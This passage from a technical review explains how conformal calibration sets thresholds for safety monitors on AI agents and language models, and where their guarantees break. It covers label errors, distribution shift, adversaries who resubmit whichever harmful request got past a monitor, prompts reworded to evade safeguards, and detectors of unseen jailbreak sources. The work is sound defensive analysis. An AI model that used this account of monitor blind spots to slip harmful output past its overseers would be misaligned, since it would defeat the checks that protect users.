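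In its developers' tests, the e-valuator beat a single calibrated threshold. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence, both methods had a 40% limit on false alarms. The e-valuator caught 78% of failures with 31% false alarms, while the single threshold caught 36% with 12%. The single threshold may have stayed so far below the limit because of ties. The verifier for the tool-using agents was Claude Haiku 3.5, which wrote its probability as text. If it repeated a few round numbers, many runs would have tied at the threshold, where this rule raises no alarm. On MATH, with a 30% limit, the e-valuator flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

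These results seem to conflict with those of Schirmer and colleagues, who found the single threshold faster. The quality of the verifier may partly explain the difference. In their harmful-content tests, the e-valuator had the most power with Llama Guard, and the single threshold had the most with the specially trained verifier. If a verifier's score drops sharply after a mistake, one low score is enough and waiting for more adds delay. If each score is only weak evidence, combining several works better. Two datasets can't establish this pattern, but a team can check it on its own data. With only a few dozen labelled runs, the single threshold is the practical choice for either kind of verifier, because the e-valuator needs enough runs of every length to train its classifiers.

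The two papers also disagree on whether the e-valuator can limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues say it can limit only false alarms, while Sadhuka and colleagues say a user can swap the two hypotheses. The swapped test collects evidence that a run is *safe* and clears the run once there is enough. This limits how often an unsafe run is cleared, but it gives early all-clears instead of early alarms. A simpler solution is to keep the original ratio and set the alarm level from the highest ratio in each unsafe run, as with the robot band that limits misses. Those runs must not have been used to train the classifiers.

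### Blocking harmful actions on a phone

Alarms are more urgent for software agents because their actions can be irreversible. An agent that operates a phone might send a payment or grant an app access to private photos. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks each tap, swipe or typed entry before it happens. A trained model called the Guardian estimates the risk of the proposed action, given the screen and the user's original request. If the estimated risk is low enough, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or abort.

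The threshold comes from conformal risk control. Let $s_i$ be one minus the Guardian's risk for action $i$ in the calibration set, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if not. The loss for a threshold $\lambda$ is 1 when an action is harmful and the phone executes it:

$$L_i(\lambda) = \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i > \lambda\}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \min\left\{\lambda : \frac{1}{n+1}\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)\right) \le \alpha\right\}.$$

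With 999 calibration actions and a 1% limit, at most nine harmful actions can score above the threshold. If the calibration set contains nine or fewer harmful actions, the rule lets every action through.

Feng and colleagues say that a 1% limit means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. The formula gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. If the system blocks half of the proposals, up to 2% of the executed actions can be harmful. The limit also applies per action, so a task with 50 proposed actions could lead to an average of 0.5 harmful actions being executed.

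Feng and colleagues wrote 150 risky phone tasks for testing, including requests for harmful acts and on-screen messages meant to hijack the agent. The table compares AutoGLM, a phone agent, with the full CORA system.

| | AutoGLM alone | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Tasks handled correctly | 44% | 80% |
| Accuracy of interventions (F1) | 40% | 85% |
| Unnecessary interventions | 1.6% | 19% |

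CORA was much better at recognising when to step in, but it didn't lower the harm rate. Feng and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's harm rate was only 0.4% because agents that give up early have few chances to do harm. The same effect could make AutoGLM look safer than it is. The conformal limit doesn't cover this test, because the researchers deliberately kept the risky tasks separate from the calibration data.

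On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the risky cases but wrongly flagged 54% of the safe ones. AutoGLM alone caught 44% and wrongly flagged 26%. On 20 ordinary tasks, CORA completed eight and AutoGLM six, a difference too small to mean much.

### Failures hidden behind a good answer

An agent can also fail at a step that nobody sees in its final answer, for example by relying on a document that doesn't support what it says. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore calibrate on whole runs. They score each search, tool call and answer, and combine the step risks $r_1,\dots,r_T$ into one:

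$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{T}(1-r_j).$$

This combined risk can be high because of one bad step or because of many slightly doubtful ones. Twenty steps with a 5% risk each have a combined risk of 64%, so long runs look dangerous even if nothing is wrong with any particular step.

The most realistic test used a scripted agent with real document searches but no language model. After the searches were made harder, a rule calibrated on the final answer alone accepted too many failures, 35.5% against a target of 8%. A fixed threshold on the combined risk also missed the target, at 22.9%. Only the full method, which adjusts for changed conditions, met the target, reaching 5.5% by interrupting 86% of the tasks.

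Opoku and Banahene define their target as the share of all runs that the system accepts and that then fail. The system accepted only 14% of all runs, so if the reported 5.5% follows this definition, about 40% of the accepted runs failed. The test supports the argument for checking intermediate steps, but it's weak evidence that the method would make a working agent reliable.

### Replacing words instead of stopping

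*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses safety predictions to steer a language model away from unsafe text. After each token, the system estimates the value, which is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues normally. It draws several candidates for the next token and accepts the first whose value is at least a threshold $c$. If none qualifies, it takes the candidate with the highest value.

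The guarantee limits needless interventions, meaning changes to responses that would have been safe anyway. If the values were exact, it would follow from the same evidence ratio as in the e-valuator. For a prompt that the model answers safely with probability $p$, the chance that a safe response ever falls below the threshold is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $p = 90\%$ and $c = 0.3$, this is 4.8%. In practice, a small network estimates the values from the model's internal activity, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal risk control to safe responses. The unfiltered model produces these responses, so their labels describe what would have happened without intervention, as the definition of an unsafe situation requires.

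One comparison used controlled decoding, a rival method that makes safer tokens more likely without excluding the others. The last three columns show the share of responses that a judge model classified as harmless.

| Dataset | Limit on safe responses changed | Unfiltered model | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |
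| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |

The safety gains are substantial, but the limits on needless interventions are very loose, and Einbinder and colleagues found that the actual rate closely followed the limit. An intervention here may replace only a few words, so these rates matter less than they would for an alarm that ends the conversation, where they would be intolerable. Stricter limits typically bring smaller safety gains, and no setting guarantees how many unsafe responses remain.

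### When the labels are wrong

Every guarantee in this section is about the label, so a rule calibrated on poor labels controls the wrong quantity. Opoku and Banahene give the same warning about calibrated rules with poor risk scores. In the MATH tests, o3-mini probably made few mistakes because it had the correct solutions to compare with, but a judge of harm has no such reference.

The damage depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose it overlooks 10% of unsafe responses, and the verifier also gives these high scores because they look harmless. They never reach the unsafe calibration list, so the threshold ignores them. A 5% miss limit then holds for the other 90%, but the real miss rate is

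$$0.9 \times 5\% + 10\% = 14.5\%.$$

A test with the same judge would still give 5%. If the judge's oversights were unrelated to the verifier's scores, the list would be shorter but the miss limit would still hold.

The main danger is that the judge and the verifier miss the same harms, which is likely when the two are similar. Einbinder and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B both to label the data that trained their value network and to judge the results. Their figures show that responses improved by that model's standards, but any harm it fails to detect is missing from both the training labels and the evaluation. Feng and colleagues' automated judge, built on Qwen-3, receives the same screen, request and proposed action as the Guardian. They checked the judge against human labels, but neither model can detect that a payment is going to the wrong person if the screen doesn't show it.

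The opposite mistake, labelling safe responses unsafe, causes false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, and the judge also labels 1% of the safe ones unsafe, which adds 99. For a 5% miss limit, the threshold is the tenth-highest of these 199 scores. If the mislabelled responses score like ordinary safe ones, and higher than the truly unsafe ones, the alarm will sound for about 90% of safe responses. Labelling errors affect a false-alarm limit calibrated on safe responses much less, because a few mislabelled cases make little difference among thousands of safe ones.

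If the judge labels safe responses unsafe, people can easily correct the mistake by rereading everything on the unsafe list. Unsafe responses that the judge labeled safe are harder to find. If reviewers read 300 random responses from the safe list and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the responses on that list are unsafe. But if the judge labels only 1% of all responses unsafe, it could still have missed about half of the unsafe responses. Reviewers learn more by adding a judge of a different kind and reading the responses that the two judges label differently.

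### When the prompts are not a sample of real use

The calibration texts in these studies come from competition problems, staged attacks and researchers' task lists, because those are the collections that have labels. Staged attacks can contain a different mixture of unsafe cases from real use. They also miss some harms that occur in real use, such as when a user asks for medical advice and gets a wrong dose. False-alarm limits have the same weakness, because they depend on the mixture of safe examples. A polite refusal to give a bomb recipe is safe, but it may score quite differently from a safe answer about cooking.

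The mix of risky and harmless tasks can also change the reported harm rate even when the system stays the same. Feng and colleagues combined their 150 risky tasks with 150 harmless ones and called the result realistic for deployment. CORA's harm rate fell from 4.4% to 2.2% because the harmless tasks added no harm and counted as much as the risky ones. Few people's phone use is half risky, so neither figure estimates the harm rate on a real phone.

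One remedy is to calibrate on a random sample of real traffic, with responses from the model version now in use. When unsafe responses are rare, though, reviewers may be tempted to read only the conversations that the verifier scored as suspicious, which badly biases the threshold downward. If they read only conversations with scores below 0.6, every unsafe example they find will score below 0.6, so the threshold can't exceed 0.6 even if half of all unsafe conversations score higher. Reviewers can still concentrate on suspicious conversations, but they also have to read a random share of the others, and the smaller that share is, the more weight they have to give each unsafe conversation they find in it.

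## When new situations differ from the calibration set

A miss limit depends on new unsafe situations resembling those in the calibration set. The rank argument pools the new unsafe score with the $M$ calibration scores and relies on each of the $M+1$ scores being equally likely to be the new one. Winter weather, a software update or an attacker can make this assumption false, and the alarm rule does not detect when that happens.

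### How fast the miss rate rises

The list of 39 unsafe drives gave a threshold of 6.8 metres for a 5% miss target. Suppose the simulator assumes dry roads. On snow, cars stop later than it predicts, so its forecasts are too high in situations that end with a gap below two metres. The table shows the results of adding the same error to all 39 forecasts while keeping the 6.8-metre threshold.

| Rise in unsafe forecasts | Forecasts above 6.8 metres | Miss rate |
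|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 39 | 2.6% |
| 1 metre | 3 of 39 | 7.7% |
| 2 metres | 7 of 39 | 17.9% |
| 3 metres | 13 of 39 | 33.3% |

(The first figure is below 5% because these are the drives that set the threshold. New unsafe drives on dry roads would average 5%.)

When unsafe scores rise, the miss rate grows by a larger factor for stricter targets. If the scores follow a bell curve and rise by one standard deviation, a 10% miss rate becomes 39%, a 5% rate becomes 26% and a 1% rate becomes 9%. Katz and colleagues saw the miss rate rise fairly gradually when they broke exchangeability in simulation, but no theorem guarantees a gradual rise.

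The people running the alarm may think it has improved. Snow probably raises the forecasts for safe drives too, so fewer of them fall below 6.8 metres and set off false alarms. The extra misses stay hidden until someone learns how the drives without alarms ended.

The equal-likelihood step fails in this example because the score from the snow is more likely than the others to be near the top.

### Groups hidden in the average

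Suppose the alarm never misses 90% of unsafe situations, but misses half of the other 10%, which involve motorcycles. The overall miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5\%.$$

The rank argument still holds here, because a new unsafe situation of unknown kind is equally likely to take any rank. But if we know that it involves a motorcycle, its score is probably near the top of the list, and the 5% limit doesn't apply to motorcycle situations on their own. A larger calibration set of the same kind wouldn't help, because the threshold would settle at a value that still misses half of the motorcycles.

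### A changed mix of dangers

If motorcycles rise from 10% to 30% of unsafe situations in spring, the miss rate rises from 5% to 15%. The equal-likelihood step no longer holds, because the new score is three times as likely as before to come from a motorcycle.

The damage has a ceiling as long as each kind of situation still gets the same scores. If no kind becomes more than $B$ times as common among unsafe situations, then

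$$\text{new miss rate} \le B \times \text{old miss rate}.$$

If a team expects no kind of unsafe situation to more than double its share of the unsafe situations, it can therefore keep a 5% limit by calibrating for 2.5%, which requires at least 39 unsafe examples. If only the base rate changes, the mix of unsafe situations stays the same, so $B$ is 1.

### Dangers missing from the calibration set

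No finite $B$ exists for a kind of danger that never occurred before. Suppose a city allows delivery robots on its roads, and a car's software doesn't recognise them. The software forecasts an empty road each time, so the alarm misses every unsafe situation involving a robot. If these make up 10% of unsafe situations, the overall miss rate is at least 10%, however strict the limit on the miss rate for the others.

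The argument fails here at the pooling step because there is no reason to rank the new score among the old ones. The alarm may still catch a new danger if the score is low, but that depends on the score, not the calibration.

### An adversary who picks the case

An attacker can defeat the limit without inventing a new kind of danger. Suppose someone prepares 20 harmful requests, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past a monitor. The chance that at least one gets past is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the attacker can identify a request that gets past and then keeps sending only that one, the monitor misses nearly everything they send.

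Even if all 20 requests come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the equal-likelihood step fails because the attacker selects the request with the highest score instead of a random one.

If an attacker can make at most 20 attempts, calibrating for a 0.25% miss rate keeps the chance that the alarm misses any of them at or below 5%. This requires at least 399 unsafe calibration examples, and it works only if the operator can enforce the limit on attempts and the attacker's requests are no harder to detect than those examples.

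### Updates, and alerts that change the outcome

A new simulator or camera changes the score for the same situation, so old and new scores can no longer be ranked together. If only the simulator has changed and the team kept the original sensor recordings, the team can rescore the old examples without relabelling them. If the update changes the behaviour that the alarm monitors, as a new version of a language model does, the team needs new runs and new labels.

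Alerts also distort the log after launch, because drivers react to them. Suppose 1,000 situations would have been unsafe and the alarm caught 950 of them. If drivers avoid danger in 90% of those 950, the log shows 95 unsafe situations with an alert and 50 without. The miss rate calculated from the log is 34%, although the real one is still 5%.

Recalibrating on those 145 recorded situations would raise the threshold until only six scored above it. The real miss rate would drop to 0.6%, but there would be many more false alarms.

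Changes in behaviour can also increase misses. Drivers who trust the alarm may pay less attention while it is silent. Suppose this makes 40 previously safe situations unsafe, all with scores above the threshold, so the alarm stays silent. Misses then rise from 50 of 1,000 unsafe situations (5%) to 90 of 1,040 (8.7%). Recordings made before the launch don't contain situations like these.

A team can record outcomes before launch by running the alarm silently. After launch, a team working on a language model can also keep generating unmonitored responses in private. Nobody should withhold a warning from a driver in danger to get a label, so for cars the team has to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not reacted.

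### Separate thresholds for each group

The most direct way to handle hidden groups is to rank a new situation only against unsafe examples from its own group. In the example, the team would set one threshold for motorcycles and another for everything else. The 5% limit then applies to each group, so it also holds overall if motorcycles become more common.

The method assumes that the system can recognise the group at alert time, and that old and new unsafe cases are exchangeable within each group. It needs at least 19 unsafe examples per group for a 5% limit. If motorcycles make up 10% of unsafe situations, collecting 19 motorcycle examples means recording about 190 unsafe situations in total. The motorcycle threshold will also be high, which will cause many false alarms around motorcycles.

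If the system can't recognise the group, it can use the highest of the group thresholds everywhere. The limit then holds for each group and for any mixture of them, but all drivers get the extra false alarms. This also works for overlapping groups, such as motorcycles and night driving. When there are no clear groups, localized conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to Guan, gives more weight to calibration examples that are closer to the new case. With a few dozen unsafe examples, though, very few may be close.

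### Weighting old examples

A team can also keep one list and count some of its examples more than others. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each example by how much more common its observations have become. If $P$ is the old distribution of the observations $x$ and $\tilde P$ the new one, the weight is the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{d\tilde P(x)}{dP(x)}.$$

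For an alarm with $M$ unsafe examples, the p-value of a new situation with observations $x$ and score $s$ becomes

$$p_w = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{M} w(x_i)},$$

and the alert sounds when $p_w$ is above the target miss rate. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The new situation's own weight belongs in the formula too, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) shows in its explicit version of the weights.

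Only the equal-likelihood step of the proof changes. Given the pool of $M+1$ scores, the probability that a particular score came from the new situation is proportional to its weight, rather than equal to $1/(M+1)$.

The method assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the frequency of each observation may change but the probability that it leads to danger stays the same. The team can therefore estimate the weights from unlabelled driving. The formula requires a ratio comparing new unsafe situations with old unsafe ones. Under covariate shift, this ratio equals $w(x)$ times a constant, which cancels in the formula.

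Suppose night driving rises from 20% to 40% of all driving. Night examples then get a weight of 2 and day examples 0.75. If eight of the 39 unsafe examples happened at night, including the one at 8.3 metres, the threshold rises from 6.8 to 8.3 metres for both day and night. If night driving rises to 60%, the weights are 3 and 0.5. A 5% limit requires the calibration weights to total at least 19 times the new situation's weight, which is 57 at night. They total only 39.5, so the alarm has to sound in every night situation.

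Uneven weights make the list act like a shorter one. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this makes coverage more variable, and describes a common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

In the second case, the 39 examples count as about 20.

Weighting can't help in the snow example. If the observations include the weather and all the calibration drives were on dry roads, there are no snow examples to give more weight. If the observations leave out the weather, danger follows the same forecast more often than before, which breaks the assumption.

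### When the weights themselves fail

The team has to estimate the likelihood ratio, usually by training a classifier to tell old observations from new ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this method on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. Each represents a prompt internally with between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred prompts to learn from.

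For three of the four classifiers, the estimator separated old and new prompts perfectly, so it rated every old prompt as unlike the new ones and gave them all the minimum weight. Equal weights are almost the same as no weights, so the correction did very little. The effective number of examples stayed at 300 out of 300, which here meant that the method had failed, even though it looks ideal.

Leong rechecked only one kind of shift, from harmless prompts to jailbreak prompts from public collections. In that shift, reducing each description to 32 numbers before estimating the weights helped. *Coverage* is the share of prompts whose true label is among the labels the method returns.

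| Classifier | Target coverage | Coverage with failed weights | Coverage after reduction to 32 numbers | Effective examples after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 55.5% | 88.5% | 20 |
| ShieldGemma | 90% | 69.0% | 89.5% | 85 |

With 128 numbers, the weights failed again for both. These results carry no guarantee, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful. The relationship between prompts and labels may therefore have changed too, whereas covariate shift assumes it stays the same. Leong also replaced the new prompt's own weight with a fixed value of 1.

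A team can check its estimator by splitting old data into two random halves and training the estimator to tell the halves apart. When Leong did this with one of the classifiers, the estimator was right 94% of the time on its training data but no better than chance on other data, because it had fit noise.

### Fixed weights and a limit that degrades

Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, object that the likelihood-ratio method can lose its guarantee even when nothing has changed. They choose the weights without looking at the data, for instance by counting recent examples more than old ones. The original limit holds exactly if the data are exchangeable, and otherwise loosens by an amount that depends on how far they are from exchangeable.

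Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of calibration examples and the new case, and $Z^i$ the same sequence after example $i$ and the new case swap places. The *total variation distance* $d_{\text{TV}}$ between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. For an alarm calibrated on unsafe examples, with weights between 0 and 1, the result is

$$\text{miss rate} \le \varepsilon^* + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_{j} w_j}\, d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i).$$

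Under exchangeability, a swap does not change the distribution, so every distance is zero. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) calls the extra term the coverage gap.

Suppose a team has 20 unsafe drives from this winter and 20 from last winter. The distance is zero for this winter's drives and 0.3 for last winter's.

| Weight of last winter's drives | Extra term | Limit on the miss rate for a 5% target |
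|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 5% |

With a weight of zero, only 20 drives remain, so the threshold has to be the highest of their scores. But nobody knows whether 0.3 is the right value, and a few dozen examples can't establish it. The formula is more useful for choosing weights when the team expects slow drift than for stating a limit to a regulator.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

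*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, does without assumptions about how situations change, but it has to learn the outcome each time. Let $\alpha_t$ be the miss rate that the alarm currently aims for, so that it alerts when the p-value is above $\alpha_t$. For a limit on misses, the update after each unsafe situation is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\varepsilon^* - m_t),$$

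where $m_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss makes the alarm more cautious, and each catch relaxes it slightly.

Adding up the updates over $T$ unsafe situations gives

$$\text{number of misses} = \varepsilon^* T + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

When $\alpha_t$ is zero or below, the alarm always sounds and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$. The number of misses is therefore at most $\varepsilon^* T + \alpha_1/\gamma + 1$ for any sequence of situations. With a 5% target, a starting value of 5% and a step of 0.05, the number of misses can exceed 5% of the unsafe situations by at most two.

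This can cause long periods of constant alerts. In the example, one miss cuts $\alpha_t$ from 5% to 0.25%, and each catch adds 0.25 percentage points. With 39 calibration examples, no p-value is below 2.5%, so the alarm sounds in every situation until it has caught nine more unsafe ones. At a base rate of 4%, that takes about 225 situations. A step of 0.005 avoids these periods but allows up to 11 extra misses.

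The limit also applies only to a long-run average, so all the misses could involve motorcycles or happen on the first snowy morning. The update has to count every unsafe situation, including those where an alert prevented harm. If the team counts only the ones that ended badly, the record will omit most catches, and the alarm will go off more and more often without need.

### Asking for a label instead of acting

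Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, deal with missing outcomes by never using the outcome of a prediction at all. For each new case, their system either returns a set of possible labels or asks an expert for the true one. It works through these steps:

1. It starts with a list of candidate thresholds, all with equal weight.
2. At random, for a small share of cases, it asks for the label. It can then calculate how every threshold on the list would have done, and it updates all the weights.
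3. In the other cases, it picks a threshold at random, favouring those with high weights, and returns the labels that this threshold allows.

A threshold scores higher when its prediction set includes the true label, and higher still when that set is small. The system requests labels at random times, so which labels it collects doesn't depend on whether the alarm would have sounded.

The researchers tested it on prompts to language models, each labeled as safe or as one of 13 categories of risk. They trained the classifier only on plainly worded prompts. Its accuracy was 78.5% on new prompts of that kind and 59.1% on prompts reworded to evade a safeguard. The system requested about 5% of the labels. At one setting, with 64 thresholds on its list, the system's sets averaged three labels and included the true label for 72% of the reworded prompts, counting each label request as a failure. Adaptive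 conformal inference, which saw every label, gave modestly smaller sets for similar coverage.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With $K$ thresholds and $T$ cases, the expected coverage is at least

$$\beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln K}+1}{T^{1/3}},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. For the 6,404 reworded prompts and 64 thresholds, the subtracted term is about 27 points. Even at the most cautious setting, the theory promises only 73% coverage on a stream of that length.

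A coverage guarantee, like a limit on the joint rate, does not limit the miss rate. It also assumes that an adversary fixes the whole sequence of prompts in advance, so it does not cover one who adjusts each prompt after seeing how the system responds.

### Recognising an unfamiliar source

None of these repairs limits misses in advance for a danger with no examples, but a team can try to notice when such a danger appears. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies streams of jailbreak prompts, which try to get a language model to give a harmful response. The goal is to use calibration examples from several known sources to raise an alarm when prompts start to come from a new one.

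For each prompt, the detector computes a conformal p-value against each known source, based on the model's internal activity. A prompt from source A will normally get a small p-value against source B, so one small p-value isn't enough for an alarm. It works as follows:

1. For each known source, average $-\ln p$ over the last ten prompts. This average is around 1 if the prompts come from that source, and higher if they don't.
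2. Take the lowest average, which belongs to the known source that fits best.
3. Raise the alarm if this lowest average reaches a threshold three times in a row.

Qian and colleagues used 11 sources and four language models, treating one source at a time as unknown. They compared the Persist-3 detector with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

| | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
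| New sources detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| False alarms on streams from one known source | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 |
| False alarms after a switch between known sources | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The false-alarm rates are impressive, but Persist-3 missed more than half of the new sources and SR-DKW missed about a third. Detection depended almost entirely on how far a source was from the nearest known source, with a correlation of 0.98. This is a limitation because a new source can closely resemble a known one and still get past the defences.

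In a replay of recorded prompts, the researchers added each detector to each of two existing safeguards and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review. The first safeguard alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It blocked 47.1% with Persist-3 and 49.7% with SR-DKW. The second blocked 30.4% alone, 37.4% with Persist-3 and 40.0% with SR-DKW. These figures hold only if the stricter review always prevents the harm. The streams contained only attack prompts, so a real service would first have to separate those from ordinary messages.

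### Watching for a shift in the scores

A simpler monitor uses only the scores. Leong compared the last 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from normal use. For every possible cut-off, the monitor calculates the share of scores at or below it in each sample. It raises an alarm when the largest difference between the two shares, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, passes a threshold.

In each of 800 simulated streams, 500 harmless prompts came before 300 prompts of a different kind, most of them harmful. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every stream. In 86.8% of streams, it raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. Detection was this fast on an easy test, where nearly all the traffic went from harmless to harmful at once.

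Smaller changes are much harder to detect. When the new prompts rose gradually to 15% of the stream, the monitor detected the change in 33% to 57% of streams, depending on how Leong set the threshold. The problem is worse for a team that has set its alert threshold to limit misses, because the shift that matters to it may affect only the unsafe cases. If 1% of cases are unsafe, the statistic changes by at most 0.01 even when all their scores move from the bottom of the scale to the top. One of Leong's monitors needed a difference of 0.19, so the miss rate could rise from 5% to 100% without setting it off.

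Methods that add up small deviations over time can detect weaker changes. In a simulation, one such method took about 930 prompts to detect new prompts that made up only 4% of the stream. But Leong got conflicting false alarm rates for it on mixed harmless traffic, 6.6% in one run and 100% in another, and makes no claim for the method on such traffic.

Harmless variety in the traffic can also look like a shift. When the stream combined ordinary questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on a representative sample of this mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

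### Recalibrating on the traffic the alarm will meet

Limits on false alarms fail in the same way when the safe cases change. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On harmless prompts from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. At those rates, a service with a million harmless messages a day would get 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

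Thresholds set on LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. A monitor that stays this far below its allowed false-alarm rate is probably missing unsafe prompts that it could have caught. Among other differences between the two collections, 79% of the LMSYS prompts are in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat prompts.

New safe examples are easy to collect, so a team can reset a false-alarm limit within days. Luo and colleagues argue that resetting a miss limit is feasible too, because their method needs only about 50 unsafe examples. That is reasonable when 4% of situations are unsafe, but much less so when unsafe situations are rare. Until the team has collected the new examples, the alarm runs without a valid limit. Raising the threshold in the meantime can only reduce misses, though it adds false alarms, and the team can't tell how much it reduces misses until the new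 labels arrive.

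## Checking a finished alarm rule

An auditor can't judge the claim "misses at most 5% of unsafe situations" from its wording alone. The claim may rest on 600 video frames from only six near misses, or on a threshold that the team picked because it did best in the test. To find such faults, the auditor needs to know where the examples came from, which ones the team used to set the threshold, and how the rule does on new cases.

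### Five questions, in order

1. Which error has a limit? It may be the miss rate among unsafe situations or the much weaker joint rate. The auditor should also ask whether a late alert counts as a miss, and how often the alarm sounds in safe situations.
2. Which situations does the limit cover? When Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated their robot monitor for both errors, both limits held on new episodes of familiar tasks every time the method returned a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of those calibrations, depending on the target.
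3. How many independent unsafe examples set the threshold? A 5% limit needs at least 19 if it holds on average, and at least 59 if it holds with 95% confidence.
4. How did each example get its label? The label should describe what would have happened without an alert. If the claim is about timely alerts, someone also had to mark when each failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues used a Gemini model that watched the videos, so an "early" alert is early by that model's judgement.
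5. Does the limit hold on average or for the deployed threshold? If it holds only on average, the threshold in use may miss more.

### Recomputing the rank

The auditor should ask for the number of unsafe examples, $M$, and the threshold's position, $j$, from the top of the sorted list of scores. If no scores tie, the average miss rate is $j/(M+1)$. With 50 unsafe examples and a 5% target, the threshold should be the second-highest score, which gives an average miss rate of 3.9%.

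A common mistake is to take the ordinary 95th percentile of the 50 scores, without the finite-sample correction. That is the third-highest score, which gives an average miss rate of 5.9%. Software that interpolates between neighbouring scores can return an even lower value. By default, the numerical library NumPy returns a value between the third- and fourth-highest scores, which gives an average miss rate between 5.9% and 7.8%.

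Test results will hardly show an error of one rank in the threshold. With 50 examples, such an error changes the miss rate by two percentage points, but the standard deviation of the miss rate across calibration sets is already about 2.7 points. An easier check is to run the team's code on the numbers 1 to 50 in place of real scores. Correct code returns 49. Given the numbers 1 to 18, it should return no finite threshold, because 18 examples are too few to support a 5% limit on the miss rate.

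Lalakiya (2026) audited ten published packages in *A level is not a rank*, partly by using numbered scores like these to study how software picks a rank. All seven implementations for tabular data reached the required rank. But when given too few examples for the requested level, 5 of 14 functions returned an ordinary-looking number without a warning. One forecasting package calibrates on two scores by default, and in one test its 90% intervals contained the true value only 58% of the time.

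Some teams knowingly leave out the correction. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, describe a monitor that tracks the objects a robot handles and alerts when their movements differ from those in successful demonstrations. They say they use the uncorrected quantile, that the difference is "not negligible" with a few tens of demonstrations, and that readers should treat the level as indicative. With 25 demonstrations and a 5% limit on false alarms, leaving out the correction would raise the average false alarm rate from 3.8% to 7.7%. They also calibrate on deviations both above and below the mean but alert only on those above, which reduces false alarms. They use separate demonstrations for the detector, the centre of the band and its width.

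Their paper discloses all this, so a reader who quotes its level as a guarantee would be making a mistake. The level applies to whole runs, but they check it against individual time steps. The monitor flagged 0.2% to 3% of normal steps at the 5% setting and 10% to 15% at the 99% setting. A single flagged step makes the whole run a false alarm, so these figures don't show whether the limit on runs held. Their main detection results average over settings from 80% to 95%, which would permit alarms in most successful runs, so it would be misleading to cite those results together with a 5% false-alarm rate.

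### Many moments from a few runs

Suppose a team has recordings of six near misses and takes 100 frames from each. It counts these as 600 unsafe examples and sets the threshold at the 30th-highest score for a 5% limit. If the scores within a recording are nearly the same, the 30 highest all come from one near miss. A seventh near miss then goes undetected if it scores higher than the other six, which happens about one time in seven, or 14%.

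The team's own test may still show 5%. If the team shuffles the frames before splitting them, frames from each near miss end up in both the calibration and test sets, so the test never includes a new event. Having far more examples than runs is a warning sign. Repeating the test with whole runs held out will usually expose the problem.

Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each driving scene. This may not be enough, because near misses by the same driver or at the same junction can also resemble each other.

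### Data that served twice

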